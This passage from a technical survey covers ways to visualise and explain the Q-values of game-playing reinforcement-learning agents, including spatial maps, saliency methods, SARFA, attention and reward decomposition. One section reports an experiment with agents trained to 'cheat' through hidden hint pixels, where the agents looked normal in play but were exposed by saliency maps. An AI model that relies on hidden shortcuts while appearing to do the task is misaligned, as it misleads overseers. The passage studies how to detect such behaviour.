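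In Montezuma's Revenge, Pardo and colleagues used the map to explore. The program repeatedly picked a random place that was 15 to 30 steps away according to the map, and headed for it until it arrived or had used 150% of the predicted steps. Over 5 million steps, it reached the key in the first room 398 times and often avoided the skull that patrols the floor, while a program that pressed buttons at random reached the key once. This is good evidence that the maps were useful, but only indirect evidence that the individual values were right. The researchers judged the values by eye. Each cell also covered a block of 8 by 8 screen pixels, which is too coarse to separate a narrow ledge from the gap beside it.

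In Super Mario All-Stars, heading for random destinations took the player almost to the end of the first level in 2 million steps, without any reward from the game. The researchers then combined Q-map with a DQN that learned to score points. Over four training runs of 5 million steps each, the combined agent reached the final flag 33 times and an ordinary DQN 9 times. The combined agent's final performance was 30% higher, although it had started worse. The maps reflected obstacles, but they had horizontal stripes, which come from repeating each action for four frames and don't correspond to anything in the level.

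The Q-map values don't measure the game's score. In the combined agent, the DQN had separate Q-values for that. A bright cell at the edge of a pit means that Mario can get there quickly, not that the agent values the spot.

### Placing the agent in every position

A state-value map shows how good each place is for the agent to be in. In a simple maze, the agent's position fully describes its situation, so one map can cover every situation. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) includes an example maze with glass walls and two exits worth 100 points each. The agent never receives its coordinates. One picture shows the best possible values over a grid of 50 by 50 positions, with brighter places worth more, and another shows the values the agent learned. Comparing the two can show where the agent is wrong, but this requires a maze small enough for someone to calculate the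 correct values.

Such maps also show smaller rewards. In the mazes of *Unbiased Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learned values peak at the goal, and a smaller raised area beside it corresponds to a 50-point bonus. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds arrows for the best action in each square of the small game FrozenLake, so the reader doesn't have to infer the route from the colours.

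In a video game the situation also includes enemies, shots and whatever the player has already collected. A state-value map keeps all of these fixed and changes only the player's position. For each free cell, the program saves the game, moves the player there, draws the resulting frames, runs the network, records the highest Q-value and restores the game. The map is valid for only one instant, so the program has to start again once an enemy has moved.

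All the frames in the stack have to be consistent with the player's new position. If only the newest frame shows the player there, the input depicts a player who has jumped across the screen. Making the frames consistent means deciding whether the player has been standing still or moving, and in which direction. The caption should state that choice because it can change the values.

Most games have no command for placing the player at a chosen location, so Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote Intervenidar, their own version of the Atari game Amidar. In Amidar, the player scores by travelling along the lines of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. Intervenidar can move the player and the enemies to any location and mark any line as already travelled.

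But a simulator can also produce situations that never occur in play. In Amidar, for example, the program can move the player from one corner to the opposite one without leaving the trail of travelled lines that a real player would leave. The network outputs a value anyway, and Witty and colleagues found that their network's estimates were too high in situations outside its normal play, so a bright corner on such a map may be an artefact. Using a paler shade for cells that the agent never visited in ordinary games would at least warn the reader.

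A different method needs no simulator. *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021) describes maps of a maze divided into 15 by 15 cells, with each cell coloured by the critic's average output over the agent's visits there. Arrows show the combined direction of the agent's movements. Every value comes from situations that occurred, but unvisited cells stay blank and the average mixes different situations. If a Pac-Man agent passes a junction nine times in safety, with a value of 15 each time, and once with a ghost about to catch it, with a value of 0, the junction gets an average of 13.5, which describes neither situation.

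### Games in which each action is a place

In many board games, choosing an action means choosing a square, so the Q-values already form a map of the board. The brightest legal square is the agent's move.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *NeuroHex*, Young, Vasan and Hayward (2016) trained a deep Q-network that outputs a value for each cell of a 13 by 13 board. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. The value of a cell is therefore roughly the probability of winning after a move there minus the probability of losing. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

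Those percentages describe the network's uncertainty, not luck in the game. Hex has no dice and no draws, so with perfect play from then on, every move has a true value of 1 (a win) or −1 (a loss). A map full of middling colours shows a position where the network can't predict which moves win.

A map of NeuroHex's values needs two corrections. The network also outputs values for occupied cells, which the program ignores when it chooses a move, so the map should leave them blank. The network learned only to play White. To play Black, the program first flips the board and swaps the colours, so the map must be flipped back to match the real position. The values are from the viewpoint of the player to move, so in a series of maps the bright cells are good for White and Black alternately.

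*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) describes agents that play a game like tic-tac-toe on 36 squares. They score each square by the predicted percentage of wins minus the predicted percentage of losses. A square that leads to a certain draw therefore scores 0, the same as a square with equal chances of winning and losing. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) explains that the network in the same family of games predicts wins, losses and draws separately, so all three percentages are available.

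Both papers use a display called Scores On-the-Board, which puts a small chart in each square showing how its score changed from move to move. Another display, Scores Through Time, adds a column of all 36 scores at each move, much as an action-by-frame heatmap does, but the reader has to highlight a score to find its square.

Robotics researchers have built the same kind of map for movement. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial Action Maps for Mobile Manipulation*, trained a small robot to push blocks into a corner of a room. Its network takes an overhead picture of 96 by 96 pixels and outputs a picture of the same size, in which each pixel's colour shows the Q-value of driving to that spot. The robot drives to the spot with the highest Q-value and then computes a new map. *Push Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) uses the same design.

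These colours combine the two meanings of a spatial map. The Q-value of driving to a spot depends on the trip there, including any blocks the robot pushes on the way, and on what it can do after arriving. Wu and colleagues give the network separate images of two factors in this value, the shortest distance from the robot to each pixel and the shortest distance from each pixel to the corner where the blocks belong. Higher numbers in these images mean greater distances, the reverse of Q-map.

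### Plots that group similar frames

Another well-known plot uses the same colours to show whole game situations instead of places. Each point is one situation, coloured by its state value. A method called t-SNE arranges the points so that situations producing similar activity in the network's last hidden layer, the one just before the Q-values, tend to lie close together. The plot's horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning.

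In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues mapped two hours of Space Invaders play, colouring screens from dark red for the highest values to dark blue for the lowest. Screens full of invaders had high values. Nearly empty screens did too, which the researchers attributed to the new screen full of targets that appears once the current one is cleared. Half-cleared screens had lower values because they offered less immediate reward. Some screens that looked different lay close together on the map, and the researchers' explanation was that the orange bunkers matter little near the end of a level.

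Smooth patches of colour would appear on these maps even if the network had learned nothing useful. A DQN calculates its Q-values as weighted sums of the activity in its last hidden layer, so situations with nearly the same activity must have nearly the same values. Readers can learn more from which situations are grouped together, and from which groups have values that make no sense for the game.

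In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 situations per game, each with 512 activity levels, and built a viewer that shows each situation as a point. Clicking on a point brings up its frame. The user can recolour the points by value, by time, or by features such as the player's position or the number of bricks left.

In Breakout, they found groups of situations in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. The values rose as fewer bricks blocked the tunnel and were highest once it was open. Values were also high in a group of situations where a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. Recolouring the map by time revealed a weakness that the values had not shown. With few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same situations while the ball bounced around without hitting anything.

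The Seaquest plot showed that the agent had not learned the value of rescuing divers. The game gives a large bonus for rescuing six, but the agent's values followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and did not rise when a diver was available or on board. The agent never collected more than two. In Zahavy and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, situations with a visible bonus box worth 100 had low values, which they attribute to reward clipping.

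Zahavy and colleagues also found a fault that affects other displays. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so the program fills the stack with blank ones. These opening situations formed their own groups, with wrong values. They suggest trying to repeat the first frame instead of adding blanks. A researcher who keeps the blanks should leave the first few decisions out of any plot or average.

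## Showing which parts of the picture a Q-value depends on

A Q-value display shows only the network's output. A researcher has to change the picture and see whether the value changes before saying anything about what the agent perceives. A saliency map combines the results of many such changes.

Two saliency maps of the same frame can look quite different. One may be for the Q-value of a single action and the other for the state value, and the researcher may have altered the picture differently to make each one. A caption should state which value the map is for and how the picture was altered.

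### Gradients

The cheapest method calculates the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. It uses the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the picture s:

w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

Each pixel gets a number for how fast Q(s, a) would change if only that pixel became slightly brighter. If a pixel's number is 0.3, raising its brightness by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.003. Standard deep-learning software computes the numbers for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. Many maps show only the absolute values of these numbers, so brightening a pixel that looks bright on the map may raise or lower the Q-value.

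The weakness of a gradient map is that it describes tiny changes to single pixels, which don't happen in games. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) objects that these changes can lack physical meaning and lead to pictures unlike any real frame. For example, an empty patch of sky might be bright on the map because a faint dot there would resemble a shot.

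Gradient maps are also noisy. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared several versions on Breakout and Seaquest and found the plain gradient poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave the steadiest results. Earlier tests on image classifiers had suggested that this method mostly traces edges, whatever the network has learned, but Rosynski and colleagues dispute that for game agents. They also found that rescaling the colours in every frame made the video flash, while using one scale for the whole video made the transitions smoother.

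Grad-CAM is a coarser gradient method that produces a separate map for each action. A network's image filters produce small pictures, called feature maps, that show where each filter responds. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each feature map affects an action's score on average, and adds the maps together with those averages as weights:

map for action a = f(α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + αₖLₖ)

Here L₁ to Lₖ are the feature maps, α₁ to αₖ are the average gradients for action a, and f is a function that dampens negative totals. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) applied this method to actor-critic agents, so their maps show what affects the scores behind the action probabilities. With a DQN, the Q-value would replace the score. In the shooting game BeamRider, the map highlighted the icons of the three remaining torpedoes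 even when the chosen action would not fire one. In Seaquest, an agent ran out of oxygen while the map showed no strong colour on the oxygen bar. They suggest that the agent may never have connected the bar with the end of the game.

### Blurring a patch and removing an object

Greydanus and colleagues replaced tiny changes with visible ones. Their program blurs a small round patch of the newest frame, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The altered picture is:

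I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the original picture, A is a blurred copy of all of it, and M is a soft-edged spot that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The patch's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores:

S = ½ Σ (score of a in I − score of a in I′)²

The sum runs over all actions a. For the critic, the formula uses the state value instead, giving ½(V(I) − V(I′))². Squaring removes the sign, so these maps don't show whether an object raised or lowered the value. The program blurs around every fifth pixel in each direction, so a picture of 80 by 80 pixels requires 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

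The maps led the researchers to revise their account of a strong Pong agent. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent. Another possible explanation is that their network, which carries a memory of earlier frames, could still predict the ball's path when the ball was blurred in the newest frame. The same problem arises with a DQN's stack of four frames if the program blurs only one of them.

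In the same year, Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, worked with whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour, and subtracts the new Q-value from the old one:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

Here s₀ is the picture without the object, and w is positive if the object raises the action's Q-value and negative if it lowers it. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects, which is usually small. On a frame from Ms. Pac-Man, a gradient map showed only a vague region, while the object map showed which objects mattered and how much.

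The following example uses invented numbers. A Pac-Man agent at a junction can go up, right towards a cherry, or left towards a ghost. An icon at the bottom of the screen shows that the agent has one spare life. The agent goes right.

| Picture | Q(right) | Q(up) | Q(left) | w for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | |
| Without the cherry | 6.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without the spare-life icon | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
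| Without the ghost | 8.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

On the object map for "right", the spare-life icon has the strongest colour and the ghost has none. Yet the agent would still go right without the icon, and would go left without the ghost. The map correctly shows what the Q-value of "right" depends on, but it doesn't show why the agent went right.

### Pixels that move all the Q-values together

The spare-life icon adds 2 to every action's Q-value, so it changes the state value but not which action the agent chooses. Such effects can dominate a map of Q-values. In the Seaquest measurement mentioned earlier, from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015), the average action gap was about 0.04 and the average value was 15. An object that shifts every Q-value by 0.15, just 1% of that average, has an effect almost four times the size of the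 gap without changing which action is best.

The two outputs of Wang and colleagues' dueling network made it possible to draw the two influences separately. For the racing game Enduro, they computed one gradient map for each:

value map = |∂V(s) / ∂s|

advantage map = |∂A(s, a*) / ∂s|

Here a* is the action with the highest advantage. The researchers published the maps for two moments of play. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score. The advantage map highlighted little when there were no cars in front, because steering hardly mattered then, but it did highlight a car immediately ahead.

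This is a neat illustration of the difference, but it covers two selected frames. The formula also has a loophole. The network subtracts the average of its advantage outputs before it adds the value, so a pixel that raises all the advantage outputs equally has no effect on the Q-values, but it would still be bright on the advantage map. Taking the gradient of the difference between two finished Q-values avoids this, and works for any DQN:

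∂(Q(s, right) − Q(s, left)) / ∂s

In the Pac-Man example, the corresponding masking calculation gives 0 for the spare-life icon, 1.5 for the cherry and 7 for the ghost. A map like this needs a caption naming both actions, because it explains why the agent preferred moving right over moving left, but not why it preferred moving right over moving up.

Separate maps also helped Rosynski and colleagues find programming errors. Their dueling agent was scoring 3,000 to 3,500 points despite several mistakes in its code, so the score alone would not have revealed them. When they drew the gradients for each output, those on the value side were strong but chaotic, and only the advantage side seemed to be learning. They traced the problem to a wrongly connected layer and a fault in the step that merges the two outputs.

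### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, a method designed to highlight only what matters for one chosen action. The paper illustrates the need for it with a chess position in which White moves a bishop and traps Black's queen and rook. White's own queen plays no part in the plan, but the earlier methods highlighted it because removing it makes all of White's moves worse.

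SARFA first turns the Q-values into softmax probabilities, and measures how much the chosen action's probability falls when the program removes a feature:

Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

If all the Q-values move by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and Δp is 0. Next, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes new softmax probabilities for the remaining ones, and measures how much these differ before and after the removal. The measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, is 0 when nothing has changed. The last two steps turn D into a number between 0 and 1 and combine it with Δp:

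K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score S is high only if both K and Δp are high, that is, if the feature supports the chosen action and has little effect on how the other actions compare. The three methods give quite different results on the Pac-Man example. The numbers in different columns are on different scales.

| Object removed | Iyer and colleagues | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
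|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| Spare-life icon | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Ghost | 0 | 24.5 | 0.28 |

SARFA correctly gives the icon a score of zero. Without the cherry, the probability of going right falls from 0.73 to 0.38 and the relative probabilities of the other two actions don't change, so the cherry gets a high score. Without the ghost, the probability of going right falls further, to 0.24, but "left" goes from much worse than "up" to better, which cuts K to 0.20. The ghost therefore gets about half the cherry's score, even though removing it affects the choice more. Puri and colleagues designed SARFA this way to exclude features that mainly affect other actions, so it is better for finding what makes a move good than for finding what ruled out the alternatives.

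SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, as all softmax percentages do. In Seaquest, the Q-values of the two best actions typically differ by 0.04, which makes their probabilities almost equal, so Δp will often be small.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% without any map, and 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. The results table lists 25% for Iyer and colleagues' method, although the text describes those maps as marginally better than none. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, a chess program that calculates ahead. A map may help people solve a puzzle by highlighting the right pieces, even if the program relied on something else. For Atari games, Puri and colleagues compared the maps by eye, using Greydanus and colleagues' actor-critic agents.

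Puri and colleagues note that most removal methods also can't show that an empty square or a clear path mattered. They add that removing an object can create an impossible situation, such as Pong without a paddle.

### An agent trained to cheat

We don't know in advance which pixels an ordinary agent's map should highlight. To get around this, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, with brightness that encoded the action to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained new agents to copy the expert. These agents could succeed by using the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents got random hints, so they had to use the game itself.

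After 3 million frames of training, the cheating agents and the controls both scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, highlighting the hint pixels for the cheating agents and features of the game for the controls.

The researchers then surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them.

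| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. The other 13 still chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell, even though the case was built to have one conspicuous flaw. With the maps, 21 people named the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may also have helped a little.

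The agents in this experiment had a policy and a critic but no Q-values, and the maps showed what affected the action scores. The experiment therefore supports the blurring method but doesn't directly test maps of Q-values. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that Greydanus and colleagues had inserted the important feature themselves. They did not check their maps of the Pong agent in this way.

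### Attention built into the network

The methods so far examine a finished agent from outside. *Action Q-Transformer*, whose displays of four Q-values appeared earlier, describes an agent with maps built into its design. The network divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. One part of the network, the encoder, compares the patches with one another and produces the state value. A second part, the decoder, has a learned "query" for each action and produces the advantages. For each action, it assigns weights to the patches:

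weights = softmax(q · F / √d)

Here q is the action's query, F contains the patches' features, and d is the length of the query. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. Drawing them over the picture gives one map for the state value and one for each action.

In Breakout, the map for "left" highlighted the area to the left of the paddle, and the map for "right" highlighted the area to its right. The state-value map highlighted the thinnest part of the wall and the paddle at the moment it hit the ball. In Seaquest, the state-value map highlighted the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out.

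These patterns are plausible, but *Action Q-Transformer* supports them only with selected frames and the researchers' interpretations of them. A large weight shows that the network drew heavily on a patch's features, but later layers determine how those features affect the Q-value. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the decoder assigns its weights, so a bright patch may carry information from elsewhere on the screen. Painting over the patch and recomputing the Q-values would test how they depend on that part of the screen.

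Producing these maps also requires training a new agent. In tests on 17 Atari games, the new design scored higher than Rainbow in some simple games, including Bowling and Breakout, and lower in harder ones such as Seaquest. To improve the Seaquest score, the researchers trained the agent partly to match the Q-values of an already trained Rainbow agent.

### Comparing the methods

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested how well five saliency methods reflect what a Q-learning agent computes. They trained DQN agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared the methods on 1,000 situations from each game. Two of the methods were SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blurring. The other three were occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion covers one square of the picture at a time and measures the drop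 in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers many random areas at once and averages the results. LIME divides the picture into irregular pieces and fits a simple model to the effects of removing them.

Huber and colleagues' first test replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Most maps did, but those made by blurring changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer determines the Q-values. This happened because the blurring method's formula adds up changes across all actions. The problem largely disappeared when they measured the change for only the chosen action, so that version is the better choice for a DQN.

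The second test starts with the whole picture hidden. The program uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, starting with those rated most important in the map. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. The researchers measured the Q-value and the advantage separately, and hid the picture with either black or random noise. The table gives the average scores for Pac-Man; higher scores are better.

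| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black as the fill color, occlusion was best at finding what the Q-value depends on, and SARFA was best for the advantage. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the on-screen score, while all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going but not of which way to turn, so leaving it out fits SARFA's purpose.

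With noise, both methods did worse than a map drawn at random. Their maps had been made using black, which resembles the background of most Atari games. Switching SARFA to blurring raised its advantage score with noise to 1.12, but its results with black fell to about the random level. No method did well on every measure, and LIME did best on most of them in Breakout. The scores also varied widely from one situation to the next.

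Occlusion is therefore a reasonable start for explaining why a position has a high value, and SARFA for explaining an action. Making each map twice, hiding parts of the picture in a different way each time, would show which highlighted areas depend on how the parts were hidden.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved away from single maps interpreted by eye. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over 50 frames. They repeat this on the same frames at successive stages of training, so any change in the totals must come from the network. Saliency methods can assign too much saliency to objects that are large or have sharp edges. Comparing the paddle's totals early and late in training avoids that bias, but comparing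 the paddle with the ball doesn't.

Beylier and colleagues studied two Q-learning algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and two actor-critic ones, PPO and A2C, in four Atari games. Their main saliency method works backwards through the network and divides the output among the pixels. They repeated key results with gradients and blurring. The algorithms produced different saliency patterns, which the researchers linked to how the agents coped with changes to Breakout, such as recoloured bricks. They say that saliency totals alone can't establish that an agent uses a feature, and they cite an earlier finding that researchers had tested only 7% of such claims by experiment.

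Removing one thing at a time has another weakness, which *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids by using Shapley values. Suppose two ghosts block the left corridor in the Pac-Man example. Painting over either one leaves Q(left) at 2, because the other still blocks the way, so neither appears to matter. Painting over both raises Q(left) to 9. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Whichever ghost is added first lowers the value by 7, and the second doesn't change it, so each ghost gets −3.5.

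ReShap applies this to 16 numbers that the agent's image filters compute from the picture, rather than to pixels or objects. It calculates how each number contributes to the agent's choice of action, then trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as the DQN and PPO agents they copied. In Road Runner, the tree that copied a DQN earned 98.9% of the DQN's return. In the landing game LunarLander, however, a tree earned only 45.6% of its DQN's return, even though it chose the same action in 78% of situations.

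The explanations are hard to use. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and ends at action 7. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning, so the tree doesn't show whether the agent responded to a ghost. The paper's Shapley formula also has a problem for agents that always take their best-rated action, because it averages the actions themselves, which in an Atari game are arbitrary code numbers. Applying Shapley values to the Q-values of recognisable objects would avoid both problems, but it would require running the network on many combinations of objects.

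Maier and colleagues are working on the missing ground truth for saliency methods. In June 2026 they presented two software versions of the Atari console that exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference program on all 64 games they support. Unlike ordinary emulators, both can calculate approximate gradients, for instance of a screen pixel with respect to a byte of the game's code. Because the console's workings are completely known, researchers can compare a saliency method's answer with the true cause. The initial demonstration traces how the joystick affects the screen. It covers only the console, not the neural network that plays the games, so a method that passes could still fail on a DQN.

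## Splitting a Q-value into kinds of reward and moments in time

A Q-value combines the size, likelihood and delay of the rewards an agent expects. With γ = 0.99, a certain reward of 1 that arrives in 35 steps is worth 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70. A 70% chance of the same reward right now is also worth 0.70. The two would have the same colour on an action-by-frame heatmap, so a viewer couldn't tell the delayed reward from the uncertain one.

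An agent that predicts a distribution of returns, such as C51, would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't distinguish a guaranteed reward of 1 that arrives in 35 steps from a guaranteed reward of 0.70 now. A display that showed only arrival times would also make some different actions look the same. For example, *ChronoSRL* (2026) describes two actions that lead to a goal after exactly 200 steps whenever they succeed, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%.

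*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. A reader can't tell from these two numbers that both routes yield 4 points in total, and that down has the higher Q-value only because most of the coins come sooner than the chest.

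### What a finished Q-function leaves out

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that it is impossible in general to work backwards from a trained agent's Q-values to the future they represent. The proof uses a game of two moves without discounting. The player first goes up or down, which earns nothing. The second move earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it goes the other way.

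Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the starting position also has a state value of 2. This value is the same whether the agent will go up twice or down twice, so it can't show which future the agent expects.

The theorem applies to games with more than one best policy, and it concerns the information that Q-values contain. It rules out, for instance, a program that predicts an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values. The agent's behaviour can still be found in other ways. Anyone with the rules of the two-move game and the full table of Q-values can follow the highest value from each position, leaving only the tie at the start unresolved. In a video game, a researcher can save the game and let the agent play on to see what it does.

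Such a playthrough shows what the agent does now, while its Q-values come from what happened in training. If the two differ, the playthrough won't explain the Q-value.

For this reason, Yau and colleagues keep a second record during training, which they call a belief map. For each situation and action, the map holds the expected number of later visits to every situation and action in the game, with later visits counted for less. Whenever Q-learning corrects a Q-value, the program corrects the corresponding map in the same way:

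H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current situation and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the highest-rated action in the next situation. This is the ordinary Q-learning rule with a visit in place of the reward. Multiplying each cell of the learned map by the reward available there and adding up the results gives the Q-value.

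Yau and colleagues prove that this match is exact throughout training if the Q-values and the maps are both tables that start at zero. The proof doesn't cover a DQN, because neural networks start with random numbers. When Yau and colleagues trained networks to produce the maps, the results were fuzzier but similar.

The maps showed why a badly trained blackjack agent stopped drawing cards too early. The agent had learned from a small, fixed set of experiences, and its map for drawing another card gave too much weight to going over 21. Simulated games would have hidden this error because they would have dealt cards with the true odds. In a game where a taxi fetches a passenger, subtracting one action's map from another's showed two different routes that were equally good, as in the proof.

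The taxi game has only 500 situations, far fewer than an Atari game, and Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best for small problems. They suggest mapping a short list of concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess.

### Splitting by kind of reward

Reward decomposition keeps a much smaller record. The game reports each kind of reward separately, and the agent learns one Q-value for each kind. For k kinds:

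r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The second equation holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. It holds only if every part is calculated for the same future behaviour, and some learning rules break this condition.

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three rules, called drQ, HRA and drSARSA. They differ in which action they assume the agent will take next. Suppose that in the next situation, action X has values of 1 for pellets and 5 for fruit, while action Y has 4 for pellets and 1 for fruit. X has the higher total. Before discounting, the rules pass back these values on average:

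| Rule | Assumed next action | Pellets | Fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | The one with the highest total | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| HRA | The best one for each part separately | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| drSARSA | The one taken in training, with 10% random moves | 1.15 | 4.8 | 5.95 |

HRA's total of 9 is impossible, because the agent can't take both actions at once. The drSARSA values are correct for an agent that keeps making random moves, but researchers usually switch off random moves after training. Only drQ gives the values of the agent that will play. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that its parts converge to the right values when the agent stores them in tables. Their neural-network version has no such proof, but in a small test game its parts came very close to the exact values.

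In the same game, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The parts of its Q-values showed that HRA predicted the treasure plus some extra gold for every action except taking the treasure, which would end the game. The gold part was based on the agent going for the gold next, the treasure part was based on it taking the treasure, and walking into the wall preserved both predictions.

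### Comparing two actions part by part

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting each part of the second action's Q-value from the matching part of the first's. In the following invented example, a Pac-Man agent trained with a penalty for being caught goes right instead of up.

| Kind of reward | Right | Up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | 5.0 | 7.7 | −2.7 |
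| Fruit | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Being caught | −0.9 | −2.5 | +1.6 |
| Finishing the level | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Eating ghosts | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 9.0 | 8.0 | +1.0 |

The agent modestly prefers going right overall, and the parts of the total show that it gives up many pellets in exchange for fruit and a lower risk of being caught.

With ten or more kinds of reward, a full list of differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a "minimal sufficient explanation". They add up the chosen action's disadvantages, here 2.7 + 0.3 = 3.0, then select its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. Fruit alone, at 2.0, is not enough, but fruit and the lower risk of being caught add up to 3.6.

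A second calculation finds the disadvantages that make both of these reasons necessary. Without the smaller reason, their total falls from 3.6 to 2.0, which is less than the 2.7 disadvantage from lost pellets alone. The short explanation is therefore that the agent goes right for the fruit and for safety, despite losing pellets. It leaves out finishing the level and eating ghosts.

How much this shortens an explanation depends on the game. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier version on a grid where an agent collects fruit and may be struck by lightning. The paper treated each of the eight fruit locations as a separate kind of reward and lightning as a ninth. In the vast majority of comparisons, the advantage in a single kind outweighed all the disadvantages combined. For example, when the agent preferred moving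 right to moving left, one piece of fruit gave an advantage of 0.14, against total disadvantages of about 0.12.

The margins are so narrow that an error of 0.03 in one part could change the explanation. A display should therefore keep the full list easy to access.

Each kind of reward can have its own action-by-frame heatmap, and all the heatmaps should share one colour scale. Spatial maps can also show each part of the Q-value. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) mentions a system that draws the Q-values of separate subtasks as heatmaps over the environment.

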